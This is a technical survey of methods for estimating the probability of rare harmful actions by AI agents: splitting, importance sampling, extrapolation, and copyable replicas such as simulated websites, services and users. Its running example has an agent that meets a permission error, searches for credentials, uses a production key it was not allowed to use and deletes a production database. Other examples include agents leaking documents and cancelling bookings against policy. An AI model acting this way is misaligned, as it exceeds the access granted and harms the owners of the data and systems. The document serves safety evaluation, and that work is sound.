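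*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) estimates how likely an agent is to complete difficult tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. The researchers first ran the whole task repeatedly. If no run succeeded, they divided the task into milestones and started the agent on each one from a "golden" solution, written by a person, to all the earlier ones. They then multiplied the pass rates, as in splitting. Unlike in splitting, the starting states came from a person instead of from earlier runs, and the agent could succeed only by completing every milestone in the set order.

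Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the milestone method on ten tasks that the agents could solve often enough for the success rate to be measured directly. The tasks involved terminal commands, Python code, logic and arithmetic, and had between two and eight milestones each. GPT-4o attempted six of them and GPT-3.5 the other four. For each task, the team ran 100 complete attempts and, separately, 100 attempts at each milestone. They started each attempt at a later milestone from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous one, rather than from a golden solution, which brings the method close to fixed-level splitting. The agent received the same instructions in the complete attempts and the milestone attempts, including when to submit its intermediate answers.

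They then graded the complete attempts in two ways. Under the strict rule, an attempt counted only if the agent submitted the correct answer at every milestone, in order. Under the other, only the final answer mattered. With strict grading, the milestone estimate did well, and the directly measured rate fell outside its 97.5% confidence interval on just one task of ten. With final-answer grading, the measured rate fell outside on seven, and in all seven the milestone estimate was too low:

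| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of interval | Measured, all milestones in order | Measured, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script editing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
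| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |

Counting seven misses out of ten somewhat overstates the problem. The measured rates come from 100 attempts each and have standard errors of up to five percentage points, so the misses on the marathon and Collatz tasks could easily be chance, and Secret Santa is borderline. The misses on the scavenger hunt, food sales and freon tasks are far too large to be chance. The script-editing miss probably isn't chance either, since a true rate of 0.3% would produce three or more successes in 100 attempts only about 0.4% of the time.

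Comparing the two grading rules separates two sources of bias. The last two columns describe the same 100 attempts and differ only in which ones count. In the scavenger hunt, 79 attempts ended with the right answer, but only 46 of them had every milestone right and in order. The other 33 solved the task by a route that the milestone method does not count, and more sampling would not recover them. Højmark and colleagues expect this to get worse as tasks become more open-ended. In debugging a large program, for example, there may be several bugs that an agent could reasonably fix first. In a safety evaluation, the same error would leave out routes to harm that skip a level.

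The starting state is a separate problem, which can show up as a gap between the milestone estimate and the strictly graded rate. Most of these gaps are small, as one would hope when the starting states come from the agent's own runs. The exception is script editing, where the milestone estimate was 0.1% and the strictly graded rate was 1%. Only seven of 100 attempts passed its first milestone, and those seven solutions were poor. When the team restarted the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate for the whole task rose to 4.3%. This implies that the agent finished the job about 60% of the time from the human's code, but only 1 or 2% of the time from its own.

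The measured 1% is a single success in 100 attempts, so this one task can't settle which estimate was closer. It does show how much the choice of starting state can matter, here by a factor of around forty. The lower estimate may be bad luck, since a few unequal survivors can make an estimate look biased. The human-written start has a different problem, which more runs won't fix. The proof of unbiasedness by Liu and colleagues relies on copying prefixes the model produced itself, with the right weights. A human-written prefix can't be weighted correctly because nobody knows how often the agent would have reached that state.

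For rare harms, starting from a hand-made state could make the estimate too low or too high. An agent that has searched for other credentials after a permission error has its own reasoning for doing so in its transcript. If the evaluator instead gives the production key to an agent with a clean transcript, that reasoning is missing, and the agent may be much less likely to use the key. A transcript that makes the misuse look like settled policy could make the agent more likely to use it. If the pass rate were too low by a factor of three at each of six levels, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 729.

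A non-exhaustive search of arXiv for work from 2025 onwards found no replication of the test by Højmark and colleagues. The test used models that are now old on all ten tasks, and even the rarest success had a rate of 1 to 3%, far above one in a million. So the test is decent evidence that both biases exist, but it doesn't reliably show how large they would be for a current agent and a rare harm.

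More recent work starts from states that an agent has already reached. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, built a benchmark of 69 programming tasks in which every step starts from the code that the agent left behind, instead of from a reference solution, so early mistakes carry forward. The best of nine models passed every step in 18.5% of its attempts. That figure alone doesn't show how much better the model would have done if each step had started from a reference solution. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that saves the workspace and the agent's context together whenever an attempt passes a milestone, and starts the next attempts from there. The system is designed to collect training examples, and the agent receives guidance on each subtask, so its pass rates would differ from an unguided agent's.

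The same pairing of workspace and context may allow a better form of reconstruction for remote services. The evaluator takes a recorded run that reached the level, gives the agent the exact text of that run rather than an invented prefix, and sets up a test account to match what the text describes, so that only the account is artificial. The evaluator should do this for many recorded runs, since any single run could be unusually promising or unpromising.

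### Which substitute to use

The choice depends mainly on what the agent has done to the remote service before copying. If it has only read from the service, replay is the best choice, subject to a pilot in which the evaluator tries to replay about 100 recorded prefixes several times each. If more than about one in ten prefixes never reproduces, the missing cases alone can double a pass rate of 0.1, and reconstruction is the better choice. If the agent has changed something, undo is the best choice, provided that every change goes through a proxy, has a real inverse, and has not prompted a reaction from anyone else. In all other cases, the evaluator should reconstruct the state on a test account from the agent's own recorded runs, and use hand-written prefixes only to find out whether a level is reachable.

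The evaluator can test any of these substitutes at the first level by letting some of the original runs continue uninterrupted and comparing the fraction that reach the next level with the fraction of restarted copies that do. If the true pass rate is 0.1, about 430 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a substitute that halves it. Later levels have too few uninterrupted runs for this test. If the state includes a person who has already read the agent's message, none of the three substitutes will restore it, and the evaluator needs either a method that never copies the environment or a replica that simulates that person.

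## Estimators that never copy the environment

If every run starts from the beginning and plays out once, the evaluator never has to restore a mailbox or undo a message that someone has read. Crude Monte Carlo works this way, but it needs too many runs when the harm is rare. Importance sampling needs fewer because it runs an altered agent that causes the harm more often, then reweights the results to correct for the change. Within-turn splitting copies only the text that the agent writes between two actions. Extrapolation measures the rate where the harm is common and extends the trend to where it is rare. All of these methods still need a fresh start for each run, because runs that share an account that allows only one refund will interfere with one another.

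### Reweighting complete runs

Suppose the original agent writes token y_t (a word or part of a word) with probability p(y_t | c_t), where c_t is the text in its context at that point. The altered agent writes the same token with probability q(y_t | c_t). Between the agent's actions, the environment returns responses e_j with probability E(e_j | g_j), where g_j is everything that has happened so far, including what the agent can't see. The probability of the same complete run under each agent is then

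$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid c_t)\,\prod_j E(e_j \mid g_j), \qquad Q(\text{run}) = \prod_t q(y_t \mid c_t)\,\prod_j E(e_j \mid g_j)$$

The evaluator doesn't know E, which covers such things as the chance that a shop runs out of stock or that a stranger replies. But the same factors appear in both products, so they cancel in the ratio:

$$w = \frac{P(\text{run})}{Q(\text{run})} = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid c_t)}{q(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

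The estimate is the sum of the weights w of the harmful runs, divided by the total number of runs. Its expected value is exactly p, because each run is sampled with probability Q and has weight w = P/Q. The evaluator doesn't need a snapshot or a model of the website.

The cancellation holds only if the environment responds to the same actions in the same way for both agents. This can fail if, for example, the altered agent writes more slowly and its login expires. The product must include every token that influenced the run, such as hidden reasoning and any summaries the agent writes of its earlier context. The altered agent must also be able to produce every harmful run that the original could, or the estimate will miss the ones it can't produce.

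In the database example, each of the six stages has probability 0.1. Suppose the altered agent passes each stage with probability 0.8 and otherwise writes exactly like the original. It deletes the database in 26% of runs, and each of those runs has a weight of (0.1/0.8)⁶, or about 3.8 in a million. Multiplying the two gives the true probability, one in a million. An error of 10% takes about 280 runs, compared with 32,400 for splitting.

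That calculation assumes that the agent controls every stage. The first stage, meeting a permission error, depends on the server, so altering the agent doesn't make the error more common. If the error still occurs in one run in ten, the altered agent causes the harm in about 3% of runs, and the evaluator needs about 2,950 runs. Splitting has an advantage because it can copy a run in which the error has already occurred.

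### Why long runs defeat the weights

An alteration rarely changes only six decisions. Retraining a model or shifting its internal activations slightly changes the probability of almost every token. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is independent of the others. Over 2,000 tokens, the sum of these logarithms has a variance of 2,000 × 0.05² = 5.

A sum of so many small terms is roughly normal, and the weights must average 1. The average squared weight is then e⁵, or about 148, so the variance of the weights is about 147. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. It equals the number of runs divided by the average squared weight, which is about 67 for 10,000 runs.

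| Tokens that differ | Variance of the log-weight | What 10,000 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 6,065 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 821 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 67 |
| 4,000 | 10 | less than 1 |

If this variation is unrelated to the six decisions in the database example, the required number of runs rises from 280 to about 56,500 at 2,000 tokens, already more than splitting needs, and to 8.4 million at 4,000 tokens. Splitting avoids this increase because its copies come from the original agent.

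Unstable weights usually make the estimate too low. At 2,000 tokens the typical weight is about 0.08, and a small number of runs with very large weights bring the average up to 1. A batch with none of those runs gives a reassuringly low estimate. The effective sample size doesn't reliably reveal this problem, because the evaluator can compute it only from the runs in the batch. Yang and colleagues warn that it can be high even when the batch is missing an entire route to the event.

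The best defence is to alter the agent on as few tokens as possible. If the altered agent differs from the original on only 200 of 2,000 tokens, for example only where it chooses its next command, 10,000 weighted runs are worth about 6,000 unweighted ones. The evaluator can choose when to alter the agent based on what the website has returned so far, as long as the weight uses the probabilities actually used at each token.

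### How well it works on text

The published tests of importance sampling on language models involve text responses, with no environment. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses activation steering. It computes the average difference between a model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, then adds a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes. To limit the importance weights, the paper either mixes the steered model's token probabilities with the original's or switches to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes the probability ratio exactly 1 for every later token.

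On 313 harmful requests put to five open models, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. But the comparison is weak at such low probabilities, because the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary responses per request, which would contain about one harmful response on average.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events whose reference probabilities they could compute accurately. Their method, Iterative Unalignment (September 2026), trains a small set of parameters added to the model. Training rewards a signal that tends to accompany the event and penalises departures from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty increases if the observed weights become too uneven.

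They evaluated 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events required a particular word to appear in the output, while others required several words or text that a simple classifier rated as profane. For single-word events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as crude Monte Carlo, counting the compute used for training. With outputs of 50 tokens, it needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of repetitions, compared with about 92 million for crude Monte Carlo. A factor of ten is a much looser standard than the 10% error in the database example.

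The gains were smaller for events made of several parts, which are closer to what an agent does. The gain was 35-fold for the rarest event that required three words in order, which had a probability of about one in 800,000. For a more common event of the same kind, with a probability of 0.26%, the method needed about 60 times as many samples as crude Monte Carlo, because training took 38,400 samples that the evaluator could have used to count the event directly.

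For an agent that might delete data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command itself. This would also reward attempts that lack the necessary permissions, but those only waste samples. A reward that leaves out a route to the harm is a bigger problem. If the agent can also destroy the database by running a clean-up script, training on the delete command may make that route rarer, and the few runs that take it will have very large weights.

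A later benchmark, *PosteriorBench* (2026), suggests that this problem is common even in short text. Xun, Johnson and colleagues collected a billion responses from a small Qwen model, which gave them a large sample of its own rare outputs. They then tested whether altered models produced the same kinds of output in the same proportions. Across 21 tasks with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in ten, no method matched those proportions while using little compute.

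Adding a system prompt is the easiest way to alter an agent, since the evaluator can compute the weight by scoring the same text again without the prompt. But in one of the benchmark's examples, the log-ratio between the original model and the prompted one averaged about 25 on genuine outputs, so a typical genuine output was tens of billions of times rarer among the prompted model's hits than among the original's. Letting the original model finish each response reduced such gaps considerably. These responses had at most 50 tokens, while an agent's run can have thousands.

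### Splitting the text between two actions

Until an agent sends its next action, its turn consists only of text, and the evaluator can copy text exactly. Let π_t be the probability that the action at the end of turn t is the harmful event, given everything that has happened before that turn. The probability per run is then

$$p = \text{average over ordinary runs of } \sum_t \pi_t$$

where the sum stops if the run itself reaches the harmful event. The evaluator runs the original agent as usual and pauses it at the start of a turn. Splitting over many continuations of the text gives an estimate of π_t. The evaluator then discards all of these drafts and lets the agent continue with a separate, ordinary one. If the estimates of π_t are unbiased, so is the estimate of p.

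Yang and colleagues use the same idea to compute their reference values. They add up the probabilities, at each position in a response, that the target word comes next, so a response contributes to the estimate even if the word never appears. For an agent, this works only if the evaluator can recognise the harm from the outgoing action alone, as with a delete command.

In the database example, suppose the agent drafts the delete command and sends it within a single turn. Those two stages have a combined probability of 0.01, and the other four 0.0001. Ordinary runs only have to reach the stage where the agent connects to production. If π_t is estimated accurately, about a million runs are enough for a 10% error, instead of 100 million. The evaluator has to split only in the 100 or so runs that connect, because π_t is zero where no single action could delete the database.

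A million runs is still about 30 times as many as full splitting requires. Within-turn splitting helps most when the rare step lies entirely in the text the agent writes, such as including a password in a reply to an ordinary email. Ordinary runs routinely reach the point where this could happen, and within-turn splitting then does nearly as well as full splitting. It also causes no additional harm, because the drafts never leave the evaluator's machine.

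The method works only until the next action, because the copies then need different replies from the same environment. If ten copies end in ten different commands, the evaluator can send only one, since sending it changes the environment for the others. Sending the most dangerous command would inflate the estimate, and choosing one at random loses the benefit of copying.

The evaluator can keep part of the benefit by favouring dangerous drafts and correcting for it. It gives each of K ordinary drafts a positive score s_i, sends draft i with probability s_i divided by the sum of the scores, and multiplies the run's weight by the average score divided by s_i. If one draft in ten misuses a key and scores 9 while the others score 1, the evaluator sends it half the time, with a weight of 0.2. Multiplying the two gives 0.1, the share of such drafts, so the estimate stays correct on average. This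 method requires no token probabilities, but the weights multiply from turn to turn and become uneven in long runs, and the dangerous commands actually reach the website.

For the text within a turn, the main published method is twisted sequential Monte Carlo, although the weighted ensemble of Liu and colleagues could do the same job. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) addresses outputs that can be judged only once they are complete. It uses a twist function ψ, which rates a partial text by how likely it is to end in the target. In the simplest version, the evaluator continues N texts with the original model and stops them at a series of checkpoints. At checkpoint k, text i has a ratio of its current twist to its previous one, and the evaluator draws the next N texts in proportion to these ratios, with repetition. The estimate for the turn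 is

$$\hat\pi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\psi_k(\text{text } i)}{\psi_{k-1}(\text{text } i)}$$

with ψ₀ = 1, and ψ_K equal to 1 for a harmful action and 0 for any other. If the intermediate twists were 1 above a level and 0 below it, each average would be a pass rate and the formula would reduce to ordinary splitting. The ideal twist is the continuation probability. As *Foresight* (2026) notes, any positive twist leaves the estimator unbiased.

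*Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* reports that a useful twist is hard to learn when the original model seldom produces the target, because the reward signal is then sparse. Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng proposed Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo in August 2026, which approaches this problem in stages. According to Xun and colleagues, it trains the twist on samples with progressively higher classifier scores, so training can start before the rare event has appeared in any sample.

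It therefore needs a classifier that can tell whether a text is getting closer to the harm. Xun and colleagues left the method out of their benchmark for this reason, arguing that most unwanted behaviour can only be labelled yes or no, as when an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. They did test an earlier method that trains twists from yes-or-no labels, and found it no more efficient than fine-tuning the model on collected examples. A graded score seems feasible for a destructive command, since a draft may mention deletion before it contains the command, but a password may appear in a reply without any earlier sign.

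### Extending a trend into the tail

Extrapolation needs neither copies of the environment nor weights, but it depends on the shape of the curve being extrapolated. Yang and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Jones and colleagues that measures how readily a sample of queries elicits a behaviour, then extrapolates to the far larger number of queries a deployed model receives. It can help forecast the worst query in a large deployment, but it doesn't estimate the probability of a rare behaviour on one fixed task.

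An evaluator can keep the task fixed and vary the model. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a 2026 study on the forum LessWrong, interpolates between two models, measures the failure rate at settings where failures are common, and extrapolates to the setting of interest. In its experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate was roughly linear in the interpolation setting wherever the rate was below 50%. The study proposes the same procedure for any pass/fail test, including multi-turn tests, so it could in principle apply to an agent's complete runs.

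Suppose an evaluator blends the clean-up agent with a reckless version and finds deletion rates of 10%, 3.2% and 1% at blend strengths of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. On a log scale, a straight line through these rates reaches one in a million at strength 0, which is the original agent. Observing 100 deletions at each strength takes about 14,200 runs, fewer than splitting needs. But the line must be extended far beyond the data, from strength 0.8 to 0. Even if the trend stays straight, random error in the three measured rates leaves the result uncertain by a factor of about 1.9.

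Checking that the line stays straight in the tail would require measuring the rate that is too low to measure directly. Suppose the agent also has a second route to deletion, with a constant probability of one in 100,000 that the blending doesn't affect. At strength 0.8, this would raise the measured rate from 1% to 1.001%, too small a change to notice. At strength 0, the true rate would be eleven times the estimate. Splitting can also miss a route, but its estimator is correct on average whatever the shape of the curve. The LessWrong study describes the straight line as an empirical finding that may fail in other settings.

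Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, obtain the slope of the log failure rate from a single setting. They start with a model and a version fine-tuned to avoid some failure, and push the token probabilities in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning until the failure is common. For each failed response, they compute how quickly its log-probability changes with the strength of the push. The average over the failed responses is the slope at that strength.

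This could also work for agents, because the environment's response probabilities don't depend on the strength of the push and so drop out of the derivative. Long runs are less of a problem than with reweighting. If the log-weight between the amplified and original agents has a variance of 5, averaging over 100 failures gives the extrapolated rate to within about 25%, assuming a straight line. At a variance of 25, the error is roughly 65%, while even 10,000 reweighted runs would be almost useless.

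Reichherzer and colleagues tested their extrapolation method on 41 targets, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of directly measured values. With about 1,000 labelled responses and an unlabelled scan that took fewer resources, they could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000 for versions of Qwen3-8B. They also computed importance-sampling estimates from the same responses. Importance sampling was more accurate for short code expressions that could fail in only one way, while extrapolation avoided some large misses in longer functions that could fail in several ways. This favours extrapolation for agents, whose failures are more varied still. However, these tests, too, were on generated text, and estimating a rate of one in a million would require extrapolating further than they checked.

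### Altered agents on live sites

Importance sampling and extrapolation both get their data from an altered agent that causes harm more often. In the database example, this agent would delete the production database in about 70 of its 280 runs, while 280 ordinary runs would very likely produce no deletions. The evaluator can intercept the final command, but by then the agent has already searched for credentials and logged in with a key it had no permission to use. These earlier actions need real replies for the run to continue. An agent altered to be reckless about databases may also do other damage that the evaluator isn't counting.

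These methods also need more access to the model than splitting does. Importance sampling needs the probability of every token under both agents, including those in any hidden reasoning, and the method of Reichherzer and colleagues needs the full next-token distribution from both models. Developers and anyone testing a model with public weights have this access, but outside evaluators of a closed model usually don't. Within-turn splitting only requires the provider to let the evaluator continue a partly written response. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator can still draw many complete drafts of the turn.

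On live sites, within-turn splitting with ordinary runs is the defensible choice, even though it cannot reach rare sequences of actions. Evaluators should run altered agents only where they control every service the agents can contact.

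## Building a replica that can be copied

Even if every live site could be reset, an evaluator would still need a replica, because splitting concentrates its runs where harm is likely. In the database example, 32,400 ordinary runs would delete the production database about 0.03 times on average, while the 32,400 runs of the splitting estimate would delete it about 540 times. Intercepting the delete command prevents the deletions, but 10,800 of the copies begin with an open connection to production. If those copies slow the service down or read customers' records, a later reset doesn't undo the harm. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) raises the same objection to letting any unreleased model act on live systems, since the evaluation could cause the leaks and damage it is meant to forecast.

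Evaluators have five kinds of replica to choose from, and can combine them.

| Kind of replica | Response to an action nobody anticipated | How to save and fork it | Who or what it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted website | A missing page or a dead button | Copy its database and files | The real site and its customers |
| Imitation API with a database | An error message | Copy the database | Real accounts and the people they write to |
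| Recorded traffic | None | Nothing to copy, as it never changes | All remote systems |
| Tools simulated by a language model | A plausible invention | Copy the text | Whatever the real tool would have changed |
| Simulated user | A plausible reply | Copy the conversation and backstory | The person who would have received the messages |

### Copies of websites

WebArena has only a few self-hosted sites. REAL, a 2025 benchmark, has deterministic replicas of 11 real websites, and *WebHarbor* (2026) has 153. About a third of WebHarbor's 3,518 tasks change stored data. Coding agents and 57 volunteers built its sites in about five months. They programmed only the pages, data and functions needed for a chosen set of tasks, because a site like Amazon is too large to rebuild in full.

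In a pilot of 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. The coding agents often missed these faults, so human reviewers worked through every task and asked for repairs, usually over two or three rounds. Interactive maps and live tickers are still approximations, and agents score 4 to 19 percentage points higher on the replicas than on the live sites.

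An agent that is heading towards a rare harm is likely to leave the paths the builders planned for. If the replica has no page for creating new credentials, a run that would have obtained its key there can't continue, and the estimate leaves out that route. A missing page can also push the estimate up, because an agent that can't finish its task the normal way may look for a workaround. So an evaluator who adapts a replica like this should work backwards from the harm and add the pages for deleting accounts, changing permissions and exporting data. Each page needs the original's safeguards, such as its confirmation dialog, or the harm will be easier to cause in the replica than on the real site.

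Automatic construction is faster but has the same gap. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebAnything*, built 244 sites from real web addresses without manual repair. One program explores a site and rebuilds what is observable through a browser, and a separate one checks the result. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) has a coding agent rebuild a site from screenshots, and acknowledges that the result is not identical to the original. Neither method can recover rules that exist only on the server, such as fraud checks and spending limits. The evaluator has to get those rules from the documentation or the site's owner.

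Forking a self-hosted site is straightforward. WebHarbor keeps each site's data in SQLite, a single-file database, and a reset takes 6.7 seconds on average. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), which extends WebHarbor, restores a fresh working database from a read-only original before every run. Splitting would instead restore the file saved when the run reached the level. At 6.7 seconds each, the restores in the database example would add about 1% to the agents' running time.

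The generated sites in *WebForge* (2026) keep shopping carts and submitted forms in the browser's storage, so a snapshot of the browser includes the state of the site. *OSWorld 2.0* stores a site's state as a text file and uses a cookie to tell users apart. An evaluator could load one saved file under ten cookies and get ten copies of that state on the same server.

Many replicas are deterministic, which makes them easy to test but can distort the estimated probability. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) fixes a random seed for each environment on its ten websites, so the same actions always lead to the same result, and only the model and its interface remain random. In the database example, the real server returns a permission error in one run out of ten, but a replica with a fixed seed returns it either always or never, so the estimate is one in 100,000 or zero instead of one in a million.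 The evaluator should draw a new seed at the start of each run, so that the error occurs at its real frequency. When copying a run, the evaluator keeps everything that has already happened and draws a new seed for whatever is still undecided.

### Services with a database behind them

A replica for agents that call services directly doesn't need web pages. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, imitates nine consumer services with 457 tools and keeps their data in a database. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) reports that AppWorld simplifies the real interfaces and leaves out features such as permission inheritance. On a real file service, sharing a folder also shares the files inside it, so an agent can expose a confidential document without touching it. This leak can't happen in an imitation without inheritance, so leak estimates made there would miss it.

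ClawsBench imitates Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. To check fidelity, Li and colleagues captured 169 requests and responses from real accounts and compared the imitation's behavior with them, including field names, value types and the side effects of each change. They found 11 recurring kinds of bug, which they fixed, and 65 quirks of the real services. These tests cover only the recorded requests, so the evaluator should log every request that the imitation can't handle and treat the affected runs like prefixes that never replay, reporting an upper and a lower bound on the pass rate.

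Each service runs as a separate process with its own SQLite database, which ClawsBench saves before a task. To fork a run partway through, the evaluator has to save all five databases and the agent's context at the same point in the run. Otherwise, a Slack message in the copy might link to a Drive document that doesn't exist yet.

When given full guidance on how to use the services, the agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of trials, depending on the model and the surrounding software. Splitting isn't needed to measure rates that high, but an evaluator could use the same services to test for a rarer harm. An email to an outsider only adds a row to a database, so the evaluator can count leaks exactly without anyone receiving the email.

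### Recorded traffic

A recording of a real website replays the responses the site gave when it was recorded. The agent can't change the recording, so it needs no snapshot, and ten copies of a run can share it safely. But as Xie and colleagues point out, it covers only what someone captured. Splitting steers runs towards unusual states, which are the least likely to be in the recording. When an agent sends a request that wasn't recorded, the evaluator can count it as an attempt if the request itself is the harmful event. Otherwise, the run has to stop. Recordings are therefore best for material that agents only read, such as manuals and news pages, and can be used alongside imitations of the services that agents change.

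### Tools that a language model simulates

A language model can stand in for a tool by writing the response the tool would have given. ToolEmu covered 311 tools this way in 2023. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is a pair of models trained on more than 10 million interactions in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and websites in text form. Each model receives a description of the starting state and the full history, and predicts the next response. The entire environment is text, so the evaluator can copy it exactly, and every action gets a response.

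A model that simulates the environment generates facts only when a run requires them. If ten copies each open a file that the original run never opened, they may find ten different contents. These differences don't bias the estimate, because a run from start to finish would also have drawn the contents at that point, with the same probabilities given the same history. The evaluator must still copy any notes that the simulator keeps outside the visible conversation.

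A simulator with too little memory is a bigger problem. *DynaWeb* (2026) predicts the next page from the current page, the action and the agent's instructions, but not from earlier pages. If an agent grants itself a permission and then moves to a page that doesn't mention it, the simulator has no record of the permission. Even if each page looks realistic, such a simulator can't reliably reproduce harms that build up over several pages.

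The usual tests of fidelity look at one response at a time. *WebWorld* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rate whether a predicted page correctly shows the effect of an action and to guess which of two pages is real. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) checks whether a prediction can be told apart from the result of a different action in the same state, which catches pages that are plausible but generic. Pass rates also depend on how often each response occurs, which none of these tests measures. Suppose a key from an old configuration file works one time in ten in production but half the time in the simulator. The pass rate is then five times too high, although every response looks realistic.

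Williams and colleagues came closest to matching a particular deployment. They took about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent, and had a newer model redo the final turn while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator was given the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. It could run commands on the copied code and report the real output, so it had to make up only the results that depended on the outside world.

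Another GPT-5.4-based model then saw the real and the simulated ending of each run and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of comparisons without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, while guessing would give 50%. That is a strong result for typical work, but the score barely reflects rare states. If one run in 1,000 reaches a production system and the simulator gets all of those wrong, the score falls by only 0.05 percentage points. For splitting, the evaluator should check the simulator separately at each level, against recorded responses to similar requests.

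Qwen-AgentWorld also accepts instructions about what should happen, such as a disk filling up during an installation. An evaluator could instruct it to start every run with the permission error and then multiply the result by 0.1, the frequency of the error in deployment.

### Simulated users and DIVERT

Simulated users are language models too, each given a backstory and a goal. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, combines them with imitation company databases. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, warn that simulated users tend to be too cooperative, so testing may miss an agent that breaks a rule only when a customer insists. Simulated users also drift off task. In the airline part of τ-bench, a language-model judge classified 28% of the ordinary simulator's messages as not pursuing the task's purpose.

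Nakash and colleagues built DIVERT, a system that saves the agent, the user and the environment together and branches from the saved state. It works in four steps:

1. DIVERT runs several complete conversations and takes a snapshot before every user message. The snapshot holds the conversation, the agent's internal notes, the simulated user's state, the tools' database with all changes so far, the progress counters and the random seed.
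2. A language model reads a finished conversation and picks the user message whose replacement would most change what the agent does.
3. A language model writes three alternative messages that keep the user's goal, and DIVERT chooses the one whose meaning differs most from the original.
4. DIVERT restores the snapshot, inserts the new message and lets the conversation continue. The result can then serve as a starting point for further branches.

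In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight but has no proof of insurance. The agent follows the policy and hands the case to a human. DIVERT goes back and has the customer supply an insurance confirmation number instead. The agent now cancels the booking, even though the airline's records show no insurance.

Using the open model GPT-OSS-120B, Nakash and colleagues compared 12 complete conversations per task with eight complete conversations and four branches in which the simulated user replied unusually. Averaged over airline, retail and telecom tasks, branching raised the failures found per 100,000 agent tokens from 13.6 to 16.2, and the number of tasks with at least one failure from 78 to 81. When they branched at the same points but let the simulated user reply normally, they found 15.1 failures per 100,000 tokens, but in only 75 tasks. Restarting partway therefore saves tokens,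 and the unusual replies explain why branching found failures in more tasks.

Those unusual replies are also why the share of failing branches is not a failure probability. Suppose that an ordinary customer supplies a false confirmation number 2% of the time, and that the agent then cancels wrongly with probability 0.5. After any other reply, it does so with probability 0.01. The true failure probability from this point is

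$$0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 0.02$$

If DIVERT supplies the false number in 90% of branches, about 45% of them fail, which is 23 times the true failure rate. Reweighting the branches corrects the estimate, just as importance sampling reweights the runs of an altered agent. If branches with the false number get a weight of 0.02/0.9 and all others get 0.98/0.1, the average failure rate is 0.02.

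DIVERT's actual rule makes the weights awkward. It picks a reply u only if u is one of the three candidates and the other two are both closer to the original. Ignoring ties, the weight is

$$w(u) = \frac{\pi(u)}{3\,q(u)\,F(u)^2}$$

where π(u) is the probability that the ordinary simulated user sends u, q(u) is the probability that the candidate generator writes it, and F(u) is the share of candidates closer to the original than u. Replies that resemble the original have an F close to zero, so they rarely appear and get enormous weights when they do. Even if the generator behaved exactly like the ordinary user, the average squared weight would be infinite. The estimate would then have no finite standard error, unless replies close to the original never led to failure. Choosing the branching point adds a further unknown, because the language model picks it after reading how the conversation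 ended.

DIVERT would need four changes to estimate a probability. The evaluator would use the prefix's score to choose where to branch, give each copy a new random seed instead of the saved one, let the ordinary simulated user reply, and correct the estimate for the copying. To keep some of the diversity, the evaluator could draw several ordinary replies, choose among them with known probabilities, and apply the same correction as for an agent's drafts within a turn. The joint snapshot, the hardest part to build, could stay as it is.

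### Live reading with held writes

A replica is never as rich as the live web, so a mixed design is appealing. The agent reads live pages through a proxy. When it tries to change something, the proxy holds the request in a local layer and returns a made-up confirmation. Each copy of a run has its own layer, so forking a run means copying a short list of held changes.

The necessary components exist in separate tools. *WAREX* (2025) tests web agents against faults, using a proxy that decrypts traffic and rewrites pages before they reach the agent, without changing the server. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark distinct from ClawsBench, lets agents work on 144 live platforms and blocks the one request that would complete a purchase, booking or application. When humans tried all 153 tasks, the system blocked this request every time and never blocked ordinary navigation.

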